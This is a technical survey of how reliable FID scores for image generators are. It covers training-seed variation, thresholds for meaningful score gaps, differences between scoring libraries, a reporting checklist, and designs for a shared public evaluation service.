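| SiT-B/2 | 23.3 | 0.29 | 1.24% |
| SiT-L/2 | 14.8 | 0.25 | 1.72% |
| SiT-XL/2 | 14.5 | 0.20 | 1.42% |

The standard deviation and the mean both shrink as the models improve, so the coefficient of variation stays roughly constant. Across all 76 combinations of model size and training length, it ranged from 0.74 to 2.06 percent, with a median of 1.30. Bigger models and longer training didn't make single scores more reliable relative to the mean.

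Variation between seeds can look like a faster training method. The luckiest SiT-XL run needed 1 million steps to reach the FID that the unluckiest reached after 2 million. For the two smaller sizes, the unluckiest run needed 1.25 times as many steps as the luckiest. If a paper claims a 1.3-fold speed-up from one run of each method, seeds alone could explain a difference of that size.

Guidance lowers both FID and its spread between models. Dufour and colleagues tuned the guidance strength of the 25 SiT-B/2 models separately for each model and each set of images. They used a golden-section search, which tries two strengths, discards the part of the range beyond the worse one and repeats. Each search took about 14 FID evaluations. The mean FID fell from 34.74 to 7.42, the standard deviation between models fell to 0.050, and the coefficient of variation fell from 1.26 to 0.67 percent.

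Tuned guidance also changed which models looked best. Eight of the 25 moved by at least five places, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order. The model with the best unguided FID may therefore not be the best one for a guided comparison.

The 0.67 percent may not hold for other models. In a separate test of learning rates, Dufour and colleagues trained ten copies of each size for only 100,000 steps. At the best learning rate for each size, the coefficient with tuned guidance was between 1.7 and 2.3 percent. Without several runs of the model being judged, 1.3 percent is the more cautious assumption.

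### Why the paper gives three cut-offs

Dufour and colleagues recommend different minimum gaps in different parts of their paper. They treat gaps below 1.3 percent as inconclusive in the abstract, raise the threshold to 2 percent in their advice to practitioners, and say in the section on model size that gaps under 3 to 4 percent need confirmation from several seeds. These thresholds make sense when they are calculated from the uncertainty of the difference between two scores instead of the uncertainty of one score.

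Suppose two models are equally good and each score has a standard deviation of 1.3 percent. The variances add, so the gap between the scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 1.3 \approx 1.8$ percent. If the gap is normally distributed, it will fall within 1.96 standard deviations of zero 95 percent of the time, so the conventional limit is $1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 1.3 \approx 3.6$ percent.

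| Cut-off | What it corresponds to | Chance that two equally good models differ by more |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | one standard deviation of a single score | 48% |
| 2% | slightly over one standard deviation of the gap | 28% |
| 3.6% | 1.96 standard deviations of the gap | 5% |

A reader who trusts every gap above 1.3 percent would see a winner in almost half of all comparisons between equally good models. The 2 percent rule is a quick way to dismiss small gaps, but a gap of 2.5 percent can still be due to chance. The 3 to 4 percent range is right for comparing two single runs. Dufour and colleagues describe that range as twice the coefficient of variation, but twice 1.3 percent is only 2.6 percent, which is roughly the 95 percent margin for a single score.

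If both teams report the mean of $N$ training runs, the limit shrinks with the square root of $N$:

$$\text{smallest convincing gap} \approx \frac{3.6\%}{\sqrt{N}} \times \mathrm{FID}.$$

Five runs of each model lower the smallest detectable gap to 1.6 percent of the score, and 13 runs lower it to 1 percent. To detect a gap of 0.1 between models that score about 15, each team would need around 30 runs. Few teams have the compute for that. The experiments by Dufour and colleagues, including preliminary runs, used about 100,000 hours on H100 GPUs.

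A team might retrain its own model many times but copy a rival's score from a single run. The rival's score still has a standard deviation of 1.3 percent however often the team retrains its own model, so the smallest gap the team can distinguish from chance never falls below about 2.5 percent. The comparison is even less reliable if the rival published its best run, because the lowest of ten FID scores is on average about 2 percent below the mean.

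The limit is lower when two methods use the same trained network, as in a comparison of guidance methods or samplers. Random variation in training affects both equally, so only the variation between sets of images remains. This variation was about 0.4 percent in the SiT-B/2 experiment, which gives a limit of roughly 1.1 percent. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* reduces it further where possible by starting each method from the same noise. The result holds for that network, but a retrained copy could behave differently.

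### A worked example

In this invented example, model A has a published FID of 2.10 and model B has 2.05. Both teams trained once, generated 50,000 images, and used the same code and reference statistics, with similarly tuned guidance. Team A drew its class labels at random, while team B generated 50 images per class.

B appears to lead by 0.05. Balanced labels would lower A's score by about 0.11, to 1.99, which would put A ahead by 0.06. The measured label effects range from 0.06 to 0.15, so A's score would be between 1.95 and 2.04, and A would lead by 0.01 to 0.10.

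The last check is random variation. For scores near 2.0, the 3.6 percent limit is about 0.07, which is larger than A's estimated lead. So the published order is wrong once the labels match, but the corrected order isn't established either. With little extra work, team A could score its existing model again with balanced labels and measure the label effect instead of estimating it. Only more training runs of both models could show which recipe is better.

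### Limits of the evidence on random variation

Dufour and colleagues measured only SiT models trained on ImageNet at 256 pixels. They warn that the variation may differ from 1.3 percent for other designs, training objectives and tasks. They didn't measure the Inception Score, so these limits don't apply to it. With DINOv2 features instead of Inception's, the coefficient of variation for SiT-B/2 was 0.86 percent, and it was 0.94 percent with the guidance tuned for Inception FID.

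Their mean FIDs were also much higher than the scores at the top of current tables. The lowest was 7.42, with tuned guidance, compared with 1.07 to 1.42 in the table from Zhou and colleagues. Applying 3.6 percent to a score near 1.2 is therefore an extrapolation. The relative variation there could be smaller, because about half of such a score is finite-sample bias, which differs little between models.

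There is little evidence from other kinds of models. *Ambient Dataloops* (2026) reports FIDs of 10.11 and 10.14 for two training runs of one text-to-image model with different initial weights. If the coefficient of variation were 1.3 percent, two runs would be that close about one time in eight. Text-to-image models may vary less, but one pair of runs isn't enough to tell.

Random variation also doesn't explain every difference between papers that train the same model. Zhou and colleagues report an FID of 33.02 for SiT-B/2 after 80 epochs (about 400,000 steps), again without guidance. That is below all 250 scores from Dufour and colleagues, whose lowest was 33.59. Zhou and colleagues used a sampler that adds fresh noise during sampling, while Dufour and colleagues used one that adds none. The sampler is the most likely cause of the 1.7-point (5 percent) gap, though details of training may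 differ too.

### An earlier warning from GANs

The same problem had already appeared with GANs. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven GAN variants on four small datasets. Earlier papers had tuned their own methods by different amounts, so Lucic and colleagues tried 100 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, for each variant on each dataset. All but one variant used the same network design. They then retrained the best version of each variant 50 times with different initial weights.

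No variant won on all four datasets, and Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any of them consistently beat the non-saturating GAN, a version from the original 2014 GAN paper. On CIFAR-10, the non-saturating GAN had an average FID of 58.5 with a standard deviation of 1.9, and WGAN, a later variant, averaged 55.2 with a standard deviation of 2.3 (lower is better). Fifty runs are enough to show that this difference is real. But if a team had trained each model once, the non-saturating GAN would have scored better about 13 percent of the time.

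Some differences were large but didn't carry over to other datasets. WGAN GP, a modified WGAN, had an average FID of 30.0 on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, against 55.0 for the non-saturating GAN. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, it averaged 20.3 against 6.8. A paper that tested on only one of these datasets could have reported WGAN GP as either a major advance or a failure.

Lucic and colleagues found that a weaker method with a large tuning budget could beat a stronger one with a small budget, so they called it meaningless to compare models by their lowest FID. They proposed reporting the distribution of scores each method reaches with a fixed tuning budget.

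These GANs also varied more than the SiT models. On CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the coefficient of variation was mostly between 2 and 7 percent, but one variant, LSGAN, had a mean of 87.1 and a standard deviation of 47.5 on CIFAR-10. By the same arithmetic, a coefficient of 5 percent would make any gap below 14 percent between two single runs inconclusive.

### Sizes of the errors

The table collects the errors covered so far. Averaging over more runs does not change a shift, and only matching the settings removes it. For random variation, the table gives one standard deviation, which shrinks with averaging over more runs or more sets of images.

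| Source of error | Type | Size | Where measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality 75 for one set of images only | shift | 21 points | real FFHQ faces, 256 pixels |
| Different resizing routines for the two sets | shift | up to 4.5 points on a score of 3 | StyleGAN2, FFHQ faces, 1024 pixels |
| Bilinear or bicubic enlargement | shift | 2 to 8% | FFHQ and LSUN models, 256 pixels |
| PyTorch's own Inception instead of the 2015 network | shift | 0 to 31% lower | GANs on four datasets |
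| Faithful copies of the 2015 network | shift | usually under 2% | GANs and diffusion models |
| Validation images instead of training images as reference | shift | 0.1 lower to 0.9 higher | LlamaGen GPT-B, ImageNet |
| 25,000 images instead of 50,000 | shift | about 0.66 higher | ImageNet diffusion models |
| Balanced instead of random labels | shift | 0.06 to 0.15 lower | ImageNet diffusion models |
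| Lowest of three sets of images instead of the mean | shift | about 0.04 lower | calculated from the spread of five GANs |
| Retraining with new seeds, no guidance | random | 1 to 2% | SiT, four sizes |
| Retraining with new seeds, tuned guidance | random | 0.7%, but about 2% after short training | SiT |
| New set of images from the same model | random | 0.4% | SiT-B/2 |
| Retraining with identical seeds | random | 0.1% | SiT-B/2 |
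| Gap between two single training runs | random | 1.8%, so 3.6% for a convincing gap | calculated from the SiT median |

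## Using a reference library and reporting the settings

Researchers can avoid many of these errors by scoring their images with an established program instead of writing their own. Four are in common use: pytorch-fid, torch-fidelity, clean-fid, and the evaluation script that OpenAI released with its diffusion model ADM. All four load the 2015 Inception weights, so they differ mainly in how they resize images and what reference data they supply for real images.

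### What each program fixes and what it leaves to the user

| Program | Resizing to 299 pixels | Real images or statistics supplied | Published scores it can match |
|---|---|---|---|
| pytorch-fid | PyTorch bilinear, fixed filter | none | other pytorch-fid scores |
| torch-fidelity | copy of TensorFlow's bilinear, fixed filter | small datasets such as CIFAR-10 | scores from the original IS and FID code |
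| clean-fid | PIL bicubic, filter widens | statistics for CIFAR-10, FFHQ, LSUN, AFHQ and others, but not ImageNet | scores from the original FID code and pytorch-fid, in its legacy modes |
| ADM script | TensorFlow bilinear, fixed filter | statistics for ImageNet at four sizes and three LSUN categories | scores from ADM and from later papers that use its script |

pytorch-fid takes two folders of images and prints the FID between them. The user decides how many images go into each folder, where the real ones come from, and whether the files are PNG or JPEG. An option called "dims" switches to an earlier layer of Inception with 64, 192 or 768 features, for people who have fewer than 2,048 images. Those scores are on a different scale from ordinary FID, but nothing stops a paper from printing them under the same name. On the project page, *Package for calculating Frechet Inception Distance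 (FID) using PyTorch*, the developer recommends the original TensorFlow code to anyone who needs scores exactly comparable with published ones.

Researchers still use pytorch-fid, particularly outside ImageNet. *Adaptive Fused Prior Transfer for Controllable Generative Image Compression* (2026) names version 0.3.0 and describes how it cuts each photograph into patches. It reports FID on sets of 428 and 100 photographs but not on a set of 24, because FID depends on the number of samples.

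*torch-fidelity* (Obukhov, Seitzer and colleagues, 2020) treats the quirks of the original TensorFlow code, including its resizing, as part of the definition of the metrics and reproduces them. The package computes IS, FID, KID and several other scores in one run. Many people use it indirectly, because TorchMetrics, a general library of metrics for PyTorch, relies on it for the default FID network. The TorchMetrics documentation, Lightning AI's *Frechet Inception Distance (FID)*, recommends 64-bit numbers for the best results, but the default is 32-bit, so two users of the same TorchMetrics version can get slightly different scores from the same images if one of them changes this setting.

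clean-fid fixes the resizing and can also remove the step of saving files. The user can pass it a generator in place of a folder, and the program then draws the images itself, so JPEG compression never enters. For the real images, the user names a stored set by dataset, resolution and split. All three matter. There are two sets of statistics for FFHQ at 1024 pixels, one from 50,000 photographs and one from all 70,000, and StyleGAN2 scores 3.06 against the smaller set and 2.98 against the larger. IQA-PyTorch uses clean-fid's method by default.

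The ADM script takes all the generated images in one uncompressed file, which also prevents JPEG damage. *Evaluations*, the script's guide, states that each reference file holds statistics for the whole dataset plus 10,000 individual images. The script uses those 10,000 only for precision (the share of generated images that lie close to real ones in feature space) and recall (the share of real images that lie close to generated ones). It computes IS from groups of 5,000 images in file order, so users who generate images class by class have to shuffle them first.

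The guide also makes it easy to test an installation. OpenAI published a file of 50,000 images from one of its models, for which the script should return an IS of 215.8 and an FID of 3.94, the same FID as in the ADM paper. A user who gets different scores knows that the setup is wrong before scoring a new model.

The script is a common choice for ImageNet. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* and *Elucidating Representation Degradation Problem in Diffusion Model Training* (2026) both follow it strictly. The script leaves the class labels, the sampler and the guidance to the user, so papers that all cite "the ADM protocol" can still report scores that differ by 0.06 to 0.15 depending on whether they balance the labels.

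### Correct resizing or comparable scores

The default mode of clean-fid antialiases images, but its scores can't be compared with most published ones. A team can get comparable scores by using an older program, but the images will then be aliased.

Parmar and colleagues offer two ways around this. Their clean-fid library has legacy modes that reproduce the scores of the original TensorFlow code and pytorch-fid almost exactly, so a team can generate its images once and report both an old-style and a clean score. They also have a leaderboard that lists each model's published FID, its FID recomputed with the old method, and its clean FID. The recomputed scores are averages over ten evaluations.

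| Model and task | Published | Old method, recomputed | clean-fid |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN (configuration A), faces at 1024 pixels | 4.4 | 4.39 | 4.77 |
| StyleGAN2 (configuration D), same faces | 4.34 | 4.34 | 4.78 |
| StyleGAN2 (configuration F), same faces | 2.84 | 2.83 | 3.06 |
| CUT, turning horses into zebras | 45.5 | 45.51 | 43.71 |
| MUNIT, same task | 133.8 | none | 120.48 |
| DRIT, same task | 140.0 | none | 99.56 |

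For most models with released weights, the old method gives a score within 2 percent of the published one. The main exceptions are eight models trained on 256-pixel faces, whose recomputed scores are 1 to 5 percent lower. Their published scores have much wider error bars than the recomputed ones, so the original papers probably averaged several training runs, while the leaderboard scores only one trained copy of each model.

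Configurations A and D swap places under clean-fid, but only by 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.03, so they are tied either way. MUNIT and DRIT swap places by a wide margin. The original comparison had saved their images as JPEG, so Parmar and colleagues retrained both models and saved the images as PNG. Since the training run, the file format and the resizing all changed, the leaderboard can't show which change lowered DRIT's FID from 140 to under 100.

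The leaderboard helps only when someone still has a model's weights or is willing to retrain it. It mostly lists GANs from around 2020 and has no ImageNet table. The older programs alias 1024-pixel images, so reporting both scores is worth the trouble at that size. For ImageNet at 256 pixels, clean-fid offers little because there is no aliasing to avoid, and a team that switched could no longer compare its results with years of ADM-style scores. This is probably why so many ImageNet papers still use the ADM script.

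### Retraining or rescoring many models in one codebase

Rescoring existing images can't correct for differences in training, so some groups have rebuilt the models. Kang and colleagues implemented 30 GANs in StudioGAN and trained and scored them with one pipeline. Most reached or beat their published scores. StyleGAN2 on FFHQ had an FID of 2.76, against 2.70 in the original paper. Others did worse than published. SAGAN's published FID on ImageNet was 18.28, but it scored 51.82 in StudioGAN, even though it differs only in its attention layers and learning rate from a model that StudioGAN reproduced well.

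BigGAN on CIFAR-10 has an FID of 14.73 in its original paper, 7.27 in another and 4.16 in StudioGAN. Kang and colleagues attribute their better result to different training settings, fine details of the code and how they ran BigGAN's batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale the network's internal values using a mean and a variance, which can come from a running average over training, from the current batch, or from many batches of random size that the evaluator generates beforehand. Kang and colleagues tried all three methods on one trained ImageNet BigGAN and got FIDs of 10.23, 10.86 and 8.54. No scoring program could have detected which method they had used.

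*EvalGIM* (Hall, Mañas and colleagues, 2024) is a library that generates and scores images from existing text-to-image models. It uses TorchMetrics and covers several datasets, including COCO, ImageNet and photographs of everyday objects from different world regions. One of its standard analyses reduces four datasets to about 15,000 images each, the size of the smallest, so that scores on different datasets are comparable. Those FIDs are not comparable with FID-50K. If the finite-sample bias were the same as for ImageNet models, FID would be about 1.5 points higher with 15,000 images than with 50,000. Another analysis ranks models by several metrics at once. Of four latent diffusion models in *EvalGIM*, the one with the worst FID on every dataset had the best precision.

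In *DIFFUSIONBENCH* (June 2026), Leng, Singh and colleagues released NanoGen, a single codebase for training and scoring diffusion transformers, the design behind most current ImageNet models. They checked it by retraining six published methods on ImageNet at 256 pixels. The first three in the table generate a compressed representation of the image, and the others generate pixels directly.

| Method | Published FID | NanoGen FID | Change |
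|---|---|---|---|
| RAE | 2.16 | 2.07 | −4% |
| E2E-VAVAE | 5.26 | 3.64 | −31% |
| E2E-VAVAE with REPA | 3.46 | 2.88 | −17% |
| PixNerd | 2.64 | 2.58 | −2% |
| JiT | 8.62 | 5.49 | −36% |
| PixelGen | 7.53 | 7.52 | −0.1% |

Leng and colleagues accurately describe these results as matching or improving on the published ones, but only PixNerd and PixelGen fall within the 3.6 percent difference that chance can produce between two single runs. RAE is just outside it. NanoGen's JiT scores much better than the original with 88 million parameters instead of 131 million, so it is effectively a new model with the same training objective. Even PixelGen's results agree less closely than they appear to, because its IS fell from 131.7 to 123.5.

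NanoGen also has its own scoring code, so comparing retrained models can't separate differences in that code from differences in the models. Running NanoGen's code and the ADM script on the same 50,000 images would isolate the differences due to the code.

Leng and colleagues then trained a wider range of methods with one recipe, for 80 epochs each. The best guided FID was 1.37. MeanFlow, which generates an image in a single step, scored 6.60, although *AlphaFlow* lists it at 3.33. A fixed budget favours methods that learn quickly, and Leng and colleagues expect some of the slower ones to catch up with longer training, so these results don't establish which method is best overall.

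Leng and colleagues also retrained the methods to generate images from text, which took about ten hours on 32 GPUs per model, and scored the results on three tests of how well a picture matches its prompt. Across 21 models, the correlation between ImageNet FID and these scores was between −0.377 and −0.580. Perfect agreement would be −1, since a low FID and a high text score are both good. They call this no strong correlation and recommend reporting both tasks. There is some link, since 21 unrelated pairs of scores would produce a correlation of −0.58 less than 1 percent of the time, but it is too weak for choosing between good models. For example, one model with an FID of 1.86 was among the worst at following prompts.

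### Why standard code has not ended the problem

Each dataset has its own standard. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026) uses the ADM script and its stored statistics for ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 it uses a copy of Inception from TensorFlow Hub and reference statistics that came with an earlier model. Matching earlier work on each dataset is sensible, but it keeps every old convention in use.

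Porting the code changes FID far less than changing the resizing or the reference set does. *pytorch image generation metrics* gives an FID of 3.1525 or 3.1457 between CIFAR-10's training and test images, depending on an option, and the official code gives 3.1508, a difference of under 0.2 percent.

Programs also change. According to torch-fidelity's *Changelog*, version 0.4.0, from February 2026, computes FID with new code and chooses its default network based on the requested metrics. An earlier release changed the default random seed. Obukhov and colleagues therefore include the version in their recommended citation. The ADM script fails with some versions of NumPy because NumPy 1.24 removed a name that the script uses, so people edit the script or install an older NumPy. Some teams use modified copies. *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* uses a fork of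 torch-fidelity, so the original's version number does not identify the code it ran.

Even with a frozen program, teams must decide how to run the generator. *Elucidating Representation Degradation Problem in Diffusion Model Training* generates its images with 16-bit numbers to save time, and reports no noticeable loss compared with 32-bit. That may well be right for its models, but another team would need to know the setting.

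Kang and colleagues found that many GAN papers don't mention which split of the dataset served as the reference. Comparison tables make this worse when they copy scores without their settings. *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) scores its own models with the ADM protocol and lists rival methods with FIDs "as reported in the respective publications", so a reader has to look up each publication to learn how its FID was computed.

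### A reporting checklist

*Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* is a good example of how to report the reference. It lists the source of the statistics for every evaluation and gives the number of images used for each of the four sets of statistics that had to be rebuilt, from 25,000 to 1,281,167. It also reports that one result comes from training step 480,000 instead of 500,000 because the FID was slightly lower there.

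Kang and colleagues proposed a list of good practices for GANs that covers lossless files, resizing, batch normalisation, the reference set and software versions. It omits class labels and the number of training runs, which matter more now that the leading scores are so close. The checklist below adds both and follows the order in which a team produces a score. Its entries describe an invented ImageNet model.

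| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| How the team prepared the training images | ADM's code, centre crop to 256 by 256 pixels |
| Which weights it scored, and how it chose them | running average of the weights at step 400,000, fixed in advance |
| Sampler, number of steps and numerical precision | Euler sampler, 50 steps, 32-bit |
| Guidance, and how the team tuned it | strength 1.4, chosen from five values on 10,000 separate images |
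| Number of images and rule for class labels | 50,000, exactly 50 per class, in shuffled order |
| Rounding and file format | rounded to 8 bits, one uncompressed file |
| Scoring program, version and any changes to it | ADM script, unmodified, TensorFlow 2.12, NumPy 1.23 |
| Check of the installation | FID of 3.94 on OpenAI's sample file |
| Reference | ADM's stored statistics for the ImageNet training set at 256 pixels |
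| Number of runs and the rule for the published figure | three training runs, one set of images each: 2.31, 2.36 and 2.29, reported as 2.32 ± 0.04 |
| Source of rivals' scores | copied from papers that used the ADM script and balanced labels, with exceptions marked |

Most of this information belongs in an appendix, but the caption of the results table should include what readers need to compare results, for example "FID-50K, ADM script, balanced labels, training-set reference, mean of three training runs".

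## Running the evaluation as a shared public service

A reporting checklist helps only if every team fills it in, and even then readers can compare scores only between papers whose entries match. A shared evaluation service computes the scores for the teams. One operator, such as a university group or a competition platform, accepts submissions from anyone, runs the same pipeline on all of them and publishes the results.

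### The argument for a single operator

The argument has four steps:

1. Teams score their models with different code and settings.
2. They rarely reproduce each other's pipelines exactly.
3. If one operator runs one fixed pipeline on every submission, those differences disappear.
4. Scores then become comparable across teams and over time.

There is strong evidence that code and settings differ between teams, and they can differ even within one paper. *Mimicry* (2020), which introduced a library of standard GANs, said that GANs were hard to compare because teams used different frameworks, training conditions and evaluation methods, even when they reported the same metric. *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (2026), on generators that produce an image in one step, uses two scoring programs. One computes the published FID with JiT's reference statistics. The other tracks progress during training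 and also computes a distance from Inception features, which the paper warns is not the official FID. Some of the paper's scores average three sampling seeds, and one averages six because the team had scored that model twice.

A team can reproduce another team's pipeline exactly, but it takes work. *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* rebuilt its missing reference statistics by preparing each training image exactly as an earlier method, DKDM, does. Most teams have little reason to do this, and without a shared service each new team has to repeat the work.

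A single pipeline removes differences only in the steps that the operator runs. If teams submit finished images, the operator controls the resizing, the scoring network and the reference, but not the class labels or the guidance strength. The choice of class labels alone can shift FID by more than the gap between leading models.

To keep scores comparable over time, the operator must also keep the pipeline fixed or rescore old entries whenever it changes. Even comparable scores can differ by chance, so a small gap between two single training runs is inconclusive.

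### Parts of a scoring service

*On Training Sample Memorization* (2021), which draws lessons from a large competition in image generation, argues that computing a metric should be a well-defined procedure, so that people can reliably compare results. For FID, a service could process each submission like this:

1. The team uploads its entry in a fixed format, along with a form that lists its settings.
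2. An automatic check rejects entries with the wrong number, size or type of images.
3. The server runs the scoring program inside a pinned container, a package that holds the program and exact versions of all its libraries.
4. The program compares the images' features with stored reference statistics.
5. The server publishes the score, the settings and the version number of the pipeline.

The submission format can also cause errors. ImagenHub's *Submit to ImagenMuseum* asks for a zip file of JPEG images with prescribed names, generated with random seed 42 and without special prompts written by hand. Submitters must also be the method's authors unless they have added its code to ImagenHub's own. JPEG is fine for images that people will look at, but a service that computed FID from these files would risk the JPEG errors described earlier. A single uncompressed file, like the one the ADM script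 takes, avoids this.

At 256 by 256 pixels, such a file of 50,000 colour images takes up about 9.8 gigabytes, while the images' Inception features need only 0.4 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers. The features are enough to compute FID against a new reference set or to add KID later, but rescoring after a change to the resizing routine or the scoring network requires the images. An operator who keeps them can rescore every old entry when the pipeline changes and publish the new scores under a new version number beside the old ones. After each change, the operator should also score a file with a known result, such as OpenAI's sample images.

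The usual ImageNet reference for FID is the public training set that the generators learn from. A service could compute a second FID against photographs that it never releases, much as the operator of a classification contest hides the test labels. A library can't do this, because it has to give users the reference statistics. The hidden photographs would need to resemble the training images in content and preparation, and the service would need many of them, since a small reference set raises every score.

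Without a limit on submissions, a team could upload many sets of images from one model and keep the best score. If the standard deviation of FID between sets is 0.05, the lowest of 100 scores is on average about 0.13 below the mean. Publishing every attempt would also expose this selection.

Existing leaderboards follow no common design. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) compares 24 leaderboards for generative models and related systems. Thirteen accept submissions and 17 make their evaluation data public, but only one accepts submissions and keeps its data private. Both text-to-image leaderboards in the comparison rank models by users' votes instead of an automatic score. Scores on public leaderboards aren't always computed centrally either. MTEB, which ranks models that turn text into numerical features, lets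 people submit scores they computed themselves.

### CodaLab, which scores uploaded predictions

CodaLab is an online platform for competitions. Bruintjes, Lengyel and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors*, describe how they used it from 2020 to 2023 for the VIPriors challenges, which tested computer vision models trained on little data. In the image classification task, for example, entrants had 50 training images for each of 1,000 ImageNet classes.

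Entrants ran their models on the test images using their own hardware and uploaded the predictions in a set format. CodaLab compared these with the withheld labels and updated the ranking automatically. The organisers limited how many times each entry could be scored on the test set. They saw some signs that people were registering several accounts to get around the limit, but couldn't prove it and took no action.

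The server received only predictions, so it couldn't enforce the rule that entrants train from scratch on the data provided. Instead, the organisers used technical reports to check that entries were valid, and only entries with a report could appear in the final ranking.

The same design would suit image generators, with generated images in place of predictions. It would also have the same limitation, because an operator who receives 50,000 images can't tell whether the team used the guidance strength it declared, or how many other sets it threw away.

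### BatchBench, which builds submitted code

Topf, Sanchez-Fernandez and Klambauer (2026), in *BatchBench*, describe a server that runs the entrants' code itself. The code must identify which of 2,000 chemical compounds was applied to the cells in a microscope image. The images come from 13 laboratories and other data-generating centres, and the server keeps those from four of them private. Topf and colleagues built the leaderboard partly because earlier results used different subsets, splits and metrics and so were rarely comparable.

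A submission is a public Git repository plus a commit hash that identifies one exact version. The repository must contain the training code and a Dockerfile, which the server uses to build a container. The server then passes the 46,150 private images to two functions in the container. "adapt" may adjust the model to the new, unlabeled images, and "predict" returns one answer per image. Scores appear on the leaderboard after a manual evaluation.

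Entrants never receive the private images, and anyone can read the code behind a score. But in the evaluation that Topf and colleagues describe, the operator only runs the two functions and does not retrain the model, even though the training code is in the repository. Readers could retrain it, but the published score depends on whichever training run the entrant submitted.

Topf and colleagues ran most of their baseline models three times with different seeds. A plain network classified 17.5 percent of the images correctly, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. A version designed to ignore differences between laboratories got 17.0 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. With only one run of each, either could have scored higher.

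### Three designs for scoring image generators

A service for image generators could accept finished images, as CodaLab accepts predictions. It could also accept trained models and run them, much as BatchBench does, or accept training code and train each model itself. The table shows which sources of variation each design removes.

| Source of variation | Upload images | Upload a trained model | Upload training code, operator retrains |
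|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing, Inception weights and scoring libraries | yes | yes | yes |
| Reference statistics and number of images | yes | yes | yes |
| Rounding and file format | partly, because earlier damage stays in the images | yes | yes |
| Class labels | no, the operator has to trust the team | yes | yes |
| Sampler, guidance and numerical precision | no, the operator has to trust the team | yes, if the operator sets them | yes, if the operator sets them |
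| Picking the best of several sets of images | partly, through submission limits | yes, if the operator picks the sampling seed | yes, if the operator picks the sampling seed |
| Preparation of the training images | no | no | yes, if the operator supplies them |
| Picking the best of several training runs | no | no | yes, if the operator picks the training seeds |
| Luck in a single training run | no | no | partly, by averaging several runs |
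| Unequal tuning before submission | no | no | no |

An operator who runs the generator has to decide how much to standardise. The best guidance strength differs between models, so it is fairer to let teams choose the guidance and the sampler, and to publish both. However, the operator can require 50 images per class from everyone, because no method depends on random class labels.

A limited search found no early proposals for a cloud service that computes IS or FID. The nearest thing to a standing service is the website CodeSOTA, which offers on its *CIFAR-10 FID* page to run a submitted model and publish its score. It asks for either a public checkpoint (a saved copy of the trained weights) or an online interface to the model, along with a script with a fixed code version and seed, and a description of the software environment. A May 2026 copy of the page listed no results. CodeSOTA's *ImageNet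 256x256* page makes the same offer and also lists none.

CodeSOTA's rule about seeds makes a score repeatable, but it doesn't stop a team from trying 50 sampling seeds and submitting the one with the best score. The operator would then reproduce that lucky score exactly. To prevent this, the operator should choose the seed after the team has submitted its model.

Only the retraining design can control the training seed, which mattered more than the sampling seed in the SiT experiments. If the operator chooses the seed and retrains each entry once, teams can't submit their luckiest run. The score still includes the random variation of that one run, so the operator would need several runs per entry to separate close competitors.

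Retraining can't remove differences in tuning. One team may have searched over 200 values to choose the learning rate in its submitted code, while another tried three. An operator could also tune every submission with the same budget, much as Lucic and colleagues did for GANs, but this would multiply the compute required.

### Competitions as a gold standard

In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) make the boldest case for central evaluation. They did the work at Kaggle, Google's competition platform, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

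Sculley and colleagues are mainly concerned about leakage, which happens when a model gets information about the test that it shouldn't have. Traditional machine learning tests a model on new examples of the same kind as its training data. For generative AI, they want tests on tasks unlike anything the model has seen, because a model that has already seen an answer can repeat it. Large models train on so much data that it is hard to know what was in it, so Sculley and colleagues treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone has shared it online or sent it to a model over a network.

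A fixed public benchmark lets others reproduce a result, but under this rule it counts as already leaked. Sculley and colleagues would give up reproducibility to keep robustness, and they want the field to replace fixed benchmarks with repeatable procedures that supply new tasks.

Competitions can do this because all the teams attempt the same new task at the same time. The platform can run submitted models on machines without network access, so the test data never leaves them. It can also use data that did not exist when the teams built their models. In the Konwinski Prize, a contest for models that fix software bugs, the organisers freeze the submitted models for three months and then test them on bugs reported in the meantime.

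Sculley and colleagues acknowledge that competitions often go wrong. In a contest to find artificial signals in radio telescope data, the organisers had stored the artificial signals as 16-bit numbers and the background as 32-bit numbers, which caused tiny differences in mean and standard deviation that were enough to tell them apart. They argue that thousands of competing teams find such leaks quickly, and that the organisers can then fix the problem for everyone at once.

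This is a good argument for hidden data and isolated machines, but it isn't directly about IS and FID. Sculley and colleagues hardly discuss differences between implementations of a metric. They cite research showing that years of reuse hardly changed the ranking of ImageNet classifiers, so overfitting to a reused test set was not the main problem there. They treat leakage as a separate, more serious problem. A hidden reference set would help detect a generator that lowers its FID by copying training images, but copying is only one of the problems with FID.

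The two arguments also lead to opposite requirements for a service. Sculley and colleagues want a steady supply of new tasks, while researchers who track FID need the same images, reference and pipeline every year. Scores from one competition can't be added to a table of scores from the last one. Sculley and colleagues reply to the objection that deadlines shut out valuable late entries by arguing that combining submissions rarely beats the top solutions by much, so a competition already extracts nearly everything the data offers. That may be true of the entries received, but it doesn't help someone who invents a better generator a year later.

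### Objections to a central service

The most serious objection to a shared service is that a pinned library may be enough. If every team used the same version of torch-fidelity with the same settings, the scoring code would be the same everywhere and nobody would need a server. Obukhov and colleagues recommend the package for reporting results in papers. clean-fid's *FID calculation in PyTorch with proper image resizing and quantization steps* also lists comparability across papers and research groups as a goal.

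This objection is largely right about the cheapest design, a service that only accepts images. Such a service offers modest gains over a library: confirmation that the team used the stated program, a limit on retries and perhaps a hidden reference set. A service that runs the generator adds much more, because it can check the labels, the sampler and the number of discarded sets, which no scoring library can do.

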